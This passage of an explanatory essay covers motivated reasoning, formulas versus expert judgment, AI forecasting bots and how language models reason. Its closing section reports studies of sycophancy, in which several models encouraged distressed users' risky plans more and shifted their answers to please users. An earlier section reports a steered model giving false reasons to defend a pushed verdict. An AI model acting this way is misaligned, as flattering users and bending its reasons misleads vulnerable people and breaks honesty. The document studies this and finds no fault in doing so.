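Ruth and the stranger had different evidence, but philosophers also disagree about whether two people with the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions. Permissivists think they sometimes can, while their opponents think that any body of evidence supports just one reasonable attitude. Yim's *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning* takes a definition of permissivism from Miriam Schoenfield. Subjective Bayesians are permissivists because they allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability.

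In 2005, Roger White challenged permissivists with an imaginary pill. He argued that if the evidence in a murder trial allows a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, she could just as well take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random, which seems absurd. Schoenfield replied that a reasonable juror thinks her own standards for weighing evidence are more reliable than the alternatives, so she expects her judgment to be right more often than the pill, which would be right only half the time. This explains why she shouldn't take the pill, but it doesn't show that her standards are better than those of a juror who reaches the opposite verdict, and Schoenfield doesn't think it has to.

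Axtell's *An Inductive Risk Account of the Ethics of Belief* (2019) connects this debate with James. If two people agree that a claim is 80% likely, one who cares equally about believing truths and avoiding errors will believe it, while one who cares 19 times as much about avoiding errors will withhold belief. Neither has misread the evidence, and this mild kind of permissivism is easy to accept because they still agree on the probability.

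None of this excuses motivated reasoning. Yim argues that permissivists allow for different standards of evidence, and that a desire is not one. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has defended people who look for flaws mainly in studies they dislike, arguing that the flaws are often real and that these people are responding to everything they now know. But unless they allow for their one-sided search, they make the same mistake as the players in Enke's game, who treated the numbers they could see as a fair sample.

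### What ordinary people allow

Kunda thought that people can believe what they wish only if they think they are being objective, which suggests that most people share Clifford's standard. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) tested this in three studies about everyday situations. Participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support. They asked for less evidence when a belief would be morally beneficial than when it would be morally risky. Sometimes they treated a belief's moral value as a justification in its own right, and said that another person ought to hold a belief despite poor evidence.

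Cusimano told PsyPost, in *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, that these studies show what people approve of, not how they reason. Cusimano and Lombrozo later reported in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023) that people can notice moral bias in their own thinking and still approve of it.

For the doctoral thesis *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) asked Americans how much accuracy, morality, group loyalty and emotional comfort should guide their beliefs about matters of fact. The answers fell into three patterns. "Empiricists" clearly favoured accuracy over everything else, "moralists" wanted morality to count as well, and "indiscriminates" also accepted comfort and, less strongly, loyalty.

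| Participants | Empiricists | Moralists | Indiscriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 | 22% | 59% | 18% |
| 207 | 13% | 60% | 27% |
| 1,262 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 1,264 | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| 1,249 | 20% | 49% | 31% |

The share of people holding each view varied too much between samples to show how common each view is, but empiricists were never a majority. The last sample matched the American population in sex, party and education.

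In the third and fourth samples, Jettinghoff also tested whether people reason as they say they should. Participants took a test of emotional or analytic intelligence, and he told them they had scored 20 percentiles above or below their own prediction. They rated how useful the skill was before and after hearing this. Only indiscriminates rated it more useful after good news than after bad, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment and less in the second. They openly approved of bending their beliefs this way, so they had no need to think themselves objective.

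The evidence linking what people approved of to how they reasoned has weaknesses. Participants described their principles after they had received their scores, and in the second experiment the difference between indiscriminates and moralists could have been due to chance. In Jettinghoff's last two experiments, even empiricists were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when it supported a morally attractive conclusion.

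## When do statistical formulas judge better than people?

The empiricists in Jettinghoff's surveys wanted accuracy to come first. Letting a formula make the final judgment is one way to get closer to that. A statistical system is a formula or machine-learned model fitted to recorded data, so a quarrel at home can't affect its judgments. It can still be wrong, because people choose what goes into it and the records may be misleading. Since the 1950s psychologists have given people and formulas similar facts and checked which predictions came closer to what happened.

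### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 comparisons of formulas with experts. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. About ten years later, Meehl could name only one study in which people had done better, and another psychologist soon disputed it, as Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

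In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing formulas with people on predictions in medicine and psychology. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on how the researchers counted, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly level. Experienced judges fared no better against the formulas than beginners did. People did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material.

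In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl accurately describe formulas as almost always equal or superior to human judgment, though a large share of the cases are ties. A tie still favours the formula in practice, since it is usually cheaper than an expert.

### Adding up three cues

Dawes called a linear model proper if its weights are fitted to past cases, as in regression, and improper if they come from somewhere else, such as a guess or a decision to count every cue equally.

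Suppose Ruth is hiring a clerk and has three cues: a work test, years of experience and a rating from references. She first puts the cues on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Maya, one of the applicants, scored 70 on the work test, which has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so she gets +1.

| | Test | Experience | References | Sum |
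|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Tom | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Tom is ahead when all the cues have equal weight, and he stays ahead if Ruth doubles the weight of any one cue. But if a careless clerk has just caused her trouble and she triples the weight of the test, Maya wins by 2.5 to 2. A week later, in a calmer mood, Ruth might choose Tom on the same facts.

Dawes compared several ways of combining cues. The figures below are correlations with the real outcome.

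| Method | Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 cues) | First-year grades (90 students, 10 cues) | Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human judge | .28 | .33 | .19 |
| Formula imitating the judge | .31 | .50 | .25 |
| Random weights | .30 | .51 | .39 |
| Equal weights | .34 | .60 | .48 |
| Fitted weights, on new cases | .46 | .57 | .38 |

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan chose the weights at random, except that they made sure each cue counted in the right direction. Fitted weights clearly did better only for the psychiatric patients, with 78 cases per cue. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue. With fewer, equal weights do better on new cases. Equal weighting, like take-the-best, gives up some fit to past data for more stability.

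The faculty ratings are the most quoted of these results and the weakest. The human judge was a psychology department's admissions committee, and a change in its rating scale left Dawes with only 23 students for calculating its correlation of .19. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The committee had also already rejected the applicants it thought worst, so its ratings could be tested only on those it had rated more highly. The study of grades is more convincing because none of the 80 graduate students who made predictions did better than equal weights.

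Among 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, five beat a formula that weighted every cue equally, and none beat a formula with weights fitted to the data. This counts against some critics' claim that Dawes had just found poor judges. Dawes complained that people who expected better judges to do better had had 25 years to produce them.

### Noise

Ruth's change of mind about Maya and Tom is an example of noise, which is unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. This differs from statistical noise, the unpredictable part of an outcome. Noise can occur between judges or within one judge. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, as if one had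 asked for $725 and the other for $1,275. In another study, pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their first and second ratings was only .61.

Noise makes a judgment less accurate even if it is right on average. If it is unrelated to the outcome,

accuracy = accuracy of a steady version of the judge × √(consistency)

If a judge's ratings would correlate .40 with the outcome when she is perfectly consistent, they correlate only .40 × √.61, or about .31, when she is as inconsistent as the pathologists. A formula that imitates a judge can therefore predict better than she does, because it applies her usual weights to everyone, including the people she sees when she is tired.

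The random weights in Dawes's comparison did as well as the imitations or better, so the judges' own weights were apparently not what made the imitations useful. The exact size of the weights matters surprisingly little. Suppose one judge scores people by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are unrelated cues on the common scale. The two totals have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 each, so they correlate at 4/5, or .80, although the judges disagree about which cue matters more.

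People are still needed to decide what to measure. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each, and then rated its overall severity. These ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived. A regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival, which shows that they had noticed the right things but combined them badly.

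Even the better methods predict weakly. A dean told Dawes that the formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was only .4, compared with .2 for the committee's, and that "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone supposed the other 84% was predictable. He admitted that he too wanted the future to be predictable, and suspected that this wish leads people to assume some better method must exist.

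### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for human judgment. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer would be right to override the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the records.

A prediction of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so a new fact reverses it only if that fact is more than 9 times as common among professors who stay at home as among those who go, and few facts are. If a freshly broken leg is 200 times as common among those who stay at home, the odds that he will go fall to 9 to 200, a probability of about 4%. If the observer has noticed only that he looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among those who stay at home, the odds are 9 to 2 and he will still probably go. The fact must also be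 one that the formula's cues don't already reflect, or it would be counted twice.

In practice people override formulas too often. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had started using a job test for low-skilled service work. Workers stayed about 15% longer once the test was in use, but managers who often hired against its recommendations ended up with people who left sooner. In American bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, economists compared judges who overrode a risk formula with the formula itself. They held the share of defendants released constant, because preferring to release more people is not an error of prediction. About nine in ten judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it. The rest did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the formula lacked and reacted less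 to striking details.

Some experts can spot "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding a formula, but not everyone who is allowed to override one has this skill. An organisation could find out who does by recording each override and checking the result, much as Dawes advised clinicians to write down their predictions before they knew the outcome.

People also drop formulas for mistakes they would forgive in a colleague. Dawes knew of a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had outperformed the formula. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), people who had watched a formula make errors were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

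### Judges, bail and missing outcomes

Bail is a good test for a modern formula because the judge's task is largely to predict, and courts hold records of many cases. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on New York records. They estimated that courts following its risk ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. They found that courts could do this while also reducing racial disparities. In these figures, "crime" mostly means failing to return to court, the only risk New York law asked judges to consider.

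Comparisons like this have a serious gap because researchers know what released defendants did but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a young man because of something she saw in the courtroom. If the model estimates his risk from released men with the same record, the estimate may be much too low.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts having assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 12 fail to return, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 9 fail to return. The researchers can have the model choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 6 of those 10 were among the 12 who failed to return, 80 remain free and only 6 of them fail to return, against 9 for the strict judge. This comparison uses only known outcomes.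 The study's headline figures also rely on estimates for people whom all the judges might have jailed, so they are less secure than the finding that the model ranks risk better than strict judges do.

The model's forecast is also only part of a decision. Judges may care more about violence than about missed hearings, and a model that accurately predicts the wrong outcome would not help them. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that a later analysis of New York bail cases by Ashesh Rambachan concluded that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, which leaves open how the others perform.

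Some formulas in use have a smaller advantage over people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial risk formula that many American courts consult, was right 65%. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that a repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same result, but that formulas beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback.

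COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, but such complexity may add little. *Psychological AI* describes an alternative for predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A computer selects a few cues, fits their weights by regression and then rounds them to small whole numbers. The rounded weights are less precise, as Dawes's equal weights were, but they let a judge work out the score by hand.

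### Forecasting questions nobody has seen before

Bail courts produce thousands of similar cases a year, enough to fit a formula's weights. A question such as whether a company will go public by March has no such set of past cases. Until recently this was a strong reason to expect skilled people to stay ahead on such questions, and they were still well ahead in mid-2025.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that typically search the news and ask large language models for a probability. It scores each yes-or-no question by

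bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of it)

A score of 0 means the bots and the professionals tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For example, the bots would score about −20 if they gave a 41% probability to what happened and the professionals gave it 50%. The bots averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a statistical tie, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

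A gap this small means little, because a single question can move the average by more. On an older question, whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, the professionals put the chance at 78% and the bots put it at 20%. He didn't go. Metaculus said the professionals had relied too heavily on his attendance in the two previous years and his association with Donald Trump. By the formula above, the bots gained 100 × ln(80/22), or about 129 points, on that question. In a contest of 100 questions, one like it moves the average by 1.3 points, five times the summer gap.

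The tie is between teams, and combining forecasts helps both sides. In the summer, professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI systems have also matched or beaten the best people in other contests. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had argued that bots couldn't compete. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won.

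The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Several systems' results were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. This evidence is weaker than the Metaculus results because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from those predictions.

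Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. The leading AI system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster who copied the price would also come close, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence about anyone's own judgment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters know when to ignore dramatic news, while a system anchored to market prices changes its forecast whenever the market moves. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and it concedes that its comparisons with AI cover a small sample.

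It is still unclear how far this success extends to other kinds of forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Fully scoring an answer would require knowing what the market would do after a Democratic victory and after a defeat. We will see only one of these outcomes, just as we never see what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

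## Do systems trained on vast amounts of text reason differently?

The bots that matched professional forecasters in 2026 typically get their probabilities from large language models. These models learn from almost every kind of text, and from far more of it than anyone could read, whereas a bail formula learns from records of one kind of decision. People wrote most of that text, including some who ignored base rates or believed what suited them. A model might judge better than we do because it has more evidence, or it might learn our habits of reasoning along with the facts.

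### How much language a child hears

Estimates of how many words a child hears differ by a factor of two or more. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses about 13,000 a day, or 19 million in the first four years. Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, use 20,000 a day, or 36.5 million in five years, and *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 a day. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total by age 12 at 24 to 84 million.

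Large language models get far more words than a child does on any of these estimates. Felin and Holweg estimate that the largest models of early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would need 1.8 million years to reach that total. Even GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on about as many words as a child would hear in 730 years at 30,000 words a day.

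*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of words people encounter may not be comparable to the number models are trained on, because people encounter language in a rich setting and models see only the text. A toddler who hears "cup" can usually see the cup. The model's material is better in one respect, though. Felin and Holweg point out that written text is mostly planned, grammatical and edited, while speech is repetitive and informal.

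BabyLM is a research contest that tests how much a model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child gets. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which include tracking what is in a set of boxes as somebody moves things around, and forming the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed" as people would. Many entrants trained their model on easy text before hard text, but the most effective entries instead changed the network's design or the way it learned. In a new track, a small model could also get feedback from a larger one. Some of those entries beat the organisers' baseline, but scores were generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces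 the 2026 round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, with a constant that depends on the child and the word,

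odds that a child says a word = constant × age^κ

If κ is 1, every word a child hears counts the same, and doubling her age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ for the five data sets ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At the lowest estimate, doubling her age multiplies the odds by 2^10.6, or about 1,550. Frank writes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

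Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. For these models κ stayed close to 1. He suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing mature and because the words they already know help them work out new ones. His study can't separate these effects, and parents' reports reflect both which words a child knows and how well she speaks.

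### Learning a task from a few examples

Once trained, large models can nevertheless learn from very few examples. A user can type two English words with their French equivalents, add a third English word, and get its French equivalent back. The network's settings don't change in the process. Researchers call this in-context learning because the examples are in the prompt, the text the user supplies.

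It looks less mysterious as an updating problem. Suppose that, before any example, translation into French is 1% probable as the pattern in a list of word pairs, and pairs with no pattern at all have the other 99%. If the pattern is translation, "fromage" follows "cheese" 90% of the time. If there is no pattern, that particular word turns up once in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 9,000, and

posterior odds = (1 / 99) × 9,000 ≈ 91

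One example has raised the probability of translation from 1% to about 99%. The figures are invented, and nobody has shown that a model does this calculation, but it illustrates how the prompt has to pick out a task that training has already made available, much as 16, 8, 2 and 64 pick out the powers of two for people who know them.

Building such priors takes a great deal of text. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM models through prompts alone, without further training on each task, but concluded that the models are trained on too little text for robust in-context learning to emerge. They cite a 2022 finding by Catherine Olsson and others that induction heads, the parts of a network that in-context learning depends on, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads find an earlier appearance of the current word and make whatever followed it more probable.

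A short prompt gives both a person and a model little evidence, but the model's background assumptions come almost entirely from text. A three-year-old's come from her body, the people around her and probably evolution, as well as from the language she has heard.

### The case for a deep difference

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people and language models can reach the same answer by processes with little in common. They list seven differences.

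| Divide | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from what they see, hear and share with others | Start from text |
| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Remember events, and grasp early how objects and minds behave | Store statistical links between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
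| Causality | Reason about causes and what might have been | Follow correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Judge with their identity, morals and future at stake | Predict likely words, with nothing at stake |

Their central argument is that the procedure a model uses to write treats true and false continuations the same way. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so an answer is a path through a huge network of words. On this view, a made-up fact is an ordinary output, and a model has no beliefs because it cannot test, defend or give up a claim.

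They call the resulting condition "Epistemia," in which a reader feels they know something without having judged it. This would be a problem even if every answer were correct. That part of the argument doesn't depend on what goes on inside a model, and it fits Gehlbach and colleagues' finding that people who read half an article felt they had enough information to decide.

The claim that models lack metacognition is harder to maintain. Scoring in the Metaculus contests heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a team of bots could not have tied with professionals if its probabilities were unrelated to how often it was right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that a well-judged probability is still only text. But then the lack of metacognition makes no difference to the quality of the models' judgment, at least in forecasting.

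### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that people reason differently from these systems when evidence is scarce. In their view, people make discoveries by holding a theory that the data don't yet support and using it to decide which data to collect. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird over about 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin also called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. Samuel Langley's attempt failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew. The Wrights had divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, and used that division to decide what to test.

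Felin and Holweg argue that a language model could not have reached Galileo's conclusion, because it repeats the claims most common in its training text. They think a model trained on everything written by 1633 would have output that the Sun goes round the Earth and that Galileo was deluded. They conclude that such models cannot reason or produce new knowledge, though they allow that future systems might.

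Felin and Holweg's flight example supports a weaker claim than the one they make. A person who gave the Wrights a 2% chance could still sensibly have built gliders, since the possible reward was large and a glider was cheap. She would have needed a theory about what to test, but not a belief that went beyond the evidence. They also admit that they picked a case in which the unlikely belief turned out to be true. They mention the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who defended astrology, to show that a language model trained on text up to 1633 couldn't have told his error from Galileo's insight, but most educated people of the time couldn't have either.

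Their claim about new knowledge no longer holds. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refutes two standard assumptions in computer science. One was that the time a computer needs to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero must grow essentially with the square of the list's length. The paper lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. A system that only restated the usual view would have repeated the assumption. But a proof can be checked on paper, so the result is weaker evidence about the Wrights' kind of work, in which someone has to build a thing and see whether it falls.

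### A direction for "true" and "good"

Researchers can test whether anything inside a model separates true claims from false ones by examining its activations, the numbers that make up the network's state at a given moment. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) recorded the activations of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, while asking whether it supported each of 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." One direction in the activations accounted for 26% of the variation between statements, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdict.

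The researchers then looked at plain facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b". They found a direction from these facts alone, and positions along it correlated at 0.995 with positions along the direction they had found for opinions. The model seems to represent "good" and "true" in nearly the same way.

They also changed the state directly:

new state = old state + a × V

Here V is the direction and a sets how hard to push. Pushing changed how the model rated news headlines and whether it chose "correct" or "incorrect". It did not affect the model's choice between "apple" and "banana". Pushing also changed the model's reasoning. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about frogs and toads, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes".

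Lu and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning. They found the same effect in eight models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, all older and smaller than the leading models of 2026. Because the experimenters pushed the models toward a verdict, the results show that a model's reasons can follow its verdict but not how often that happens in normal use. Belief is, at least in part, an internal state of accepting or rejecting a claim. In the smaller models, the direction matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, so it is closer to a marker of agreement than of truth.

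In *Shared Minds*, a review of 363 articles, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) argue that critics compare machines with an idealised person, when real people also rely on statistical patterns and rough approximation and share many of the same biases. Their point is fair given the middle column of the table above, as few of Enke's players noticed what was missing from their evidence. But "statistical processing" could describe systems that differ in almost everything else, and Tremblay and colleagues accept that people and machines differ in body, intention and experience.

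### Which human errors survive

Recent language models rarely make some textbook errors of judgment. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on problems like the Harvard question. In one set, a test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of non-cases, and the base rate is 1%, 10% or 30%. The right answers are about 8%, 50% and 79%, and the models were almost always close. Jhang also cites a 2026 study of the conjunction error, which is rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of judgments and people made it in 58.5%.

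The wording of a question still matters for weaker models. When Jhang embedded the numbers in a story, GPT-4o mini missed by 11 points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30, though on only four problems each. Qwen3-8B's estimates of quantities also followed an irrelevant random number almost completely, while those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved. The stronger models may simply have known more of the answers.

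Errors that involve social disapproval look different. In a 2019 experiment by Jack Cao and others, people used base rates themselves and then condemned somebody else for doing so. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the scenario, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Each model estimated who was the pilot, then estimated again after being told that one of them had talked to air traffic control. Both models first rated the man more likely to be the pilot, and both updated in the right direction.

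After some unrelated questions, the models read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about "Person X", who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this statement was from 1 to 7. People typically gave it a 3 or 4, GPT-4o a 2 and Claude a 1. In a related test with butchers, firefighters and construction workers, people judged Person X less harshly than they had for doctors, but the models still gave ratings well below the midpoint for all three jobs.

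"Hypocrisy" is probably the wrong word for what the models did. When Vitali and Banaji asked how many nurses perform surgery, the models almost always answered none. If no nurses do, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, whatever their sex. By the models' own estimates, then, Person X was wrong. That doesn't explain why Claude also gave the statement the lowest fairness rating every time. The models probably learned to condemn such remarks from people's writing or from later training. Vitali and Banaji tested no newer models, so it isn't known whether the pattern has lasted.

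GPT-4o has also behaved like a subject in a classic dissonance experiment. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Steven Lehr, Banaji and others had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the essay, and moved further when it was given an apparent choice of which essay to write. The essay was still in the conversation, so a model trained to continue text consistently might well agree with it. The effect of choice is more surprising, because the 39 laboratories that repeated a dissonance experiment with people did not find it. GPT-4o may have reproduced the result described in textbooks.

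Models can also show the biases of a person they are told to imitate. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), by Saloni Dash and others, tested eight models that were told to answer as a person with a given political or social identity. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to read a table about gun control correctly when the right answer suited that identity. Asking them to reason carefully did little to help. Kahan and colleagues reported the same pattern in people, but later researchers mostly failed to find it in its strong form. Here too, then, a model may be reproducing a familiar account of human behaviour. Both studies predate the models of 2026.

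### Agreeing with the user

Outside experiments, the user's goal is the one that most often influences a model's answer. In *Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote to six models, posing as people about to do something rash. One was a 29-year-old office worker who was going to quit and write full time, with 500 online followers, $75 a month from essays and six months' savings. The others wanted to borrow money for an online shop or to emigrate without a plan. Each finally told the model not to say that the idea wouldn't work.

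The researchers gave language models the same facts in one message, over several calm messages, or over several messages that also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. They scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100. The average was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the calm messages and 31.5 for the emotional ones. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance, so the emotion mattered more than the length of the conversation.

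| Model | Calm messages | Distressed messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |

Five of the six models encouraged the distressed user more, while Claude Opus 4.8 tended to treat distress as a reason for more caution. Paying for a company's best model did not generally protect users, since Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six, scored the replies, and the pattern was the same when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them again. Two human coders checked a sample and gave scores about 24 points higher, but ranked the replies similarly. Each figure in the table is based on 18 conversations, and the study does not include the newer models that Jhang tested.

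Some of the change could be defensible, because a person who is miserable at work has more to gain by leaving. But being miserable doesn't make 500 followers any more likely to bring in enough money for rent, and a friend with good judgment would probably have become more worried.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and training helps explain it. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. If raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, training on their ratings can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. Shin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that such training pushes models towards agreement. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it agreed with users too much.

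From the outside, sycophancy looks like a directional goal. When the facts stay the same but the user would welcome a different conclusion, the model changes its answer and its reasons. Unlike Kunda's reasoner, who builds a case for something she wants herself, a sycophantic model builds one for something the user wants, because similar answers earned high ratings in training. A user may therefore get a motivated argument even if Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that the model has no motives.

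Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether she can trust Paul with a file, and adds that she is exhausted and desperate to be rid of it. If the chatbot would have said yes whatever Paul was like, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ruth may feel surer of him, but she has learned nothing about whether he is trustworthy.
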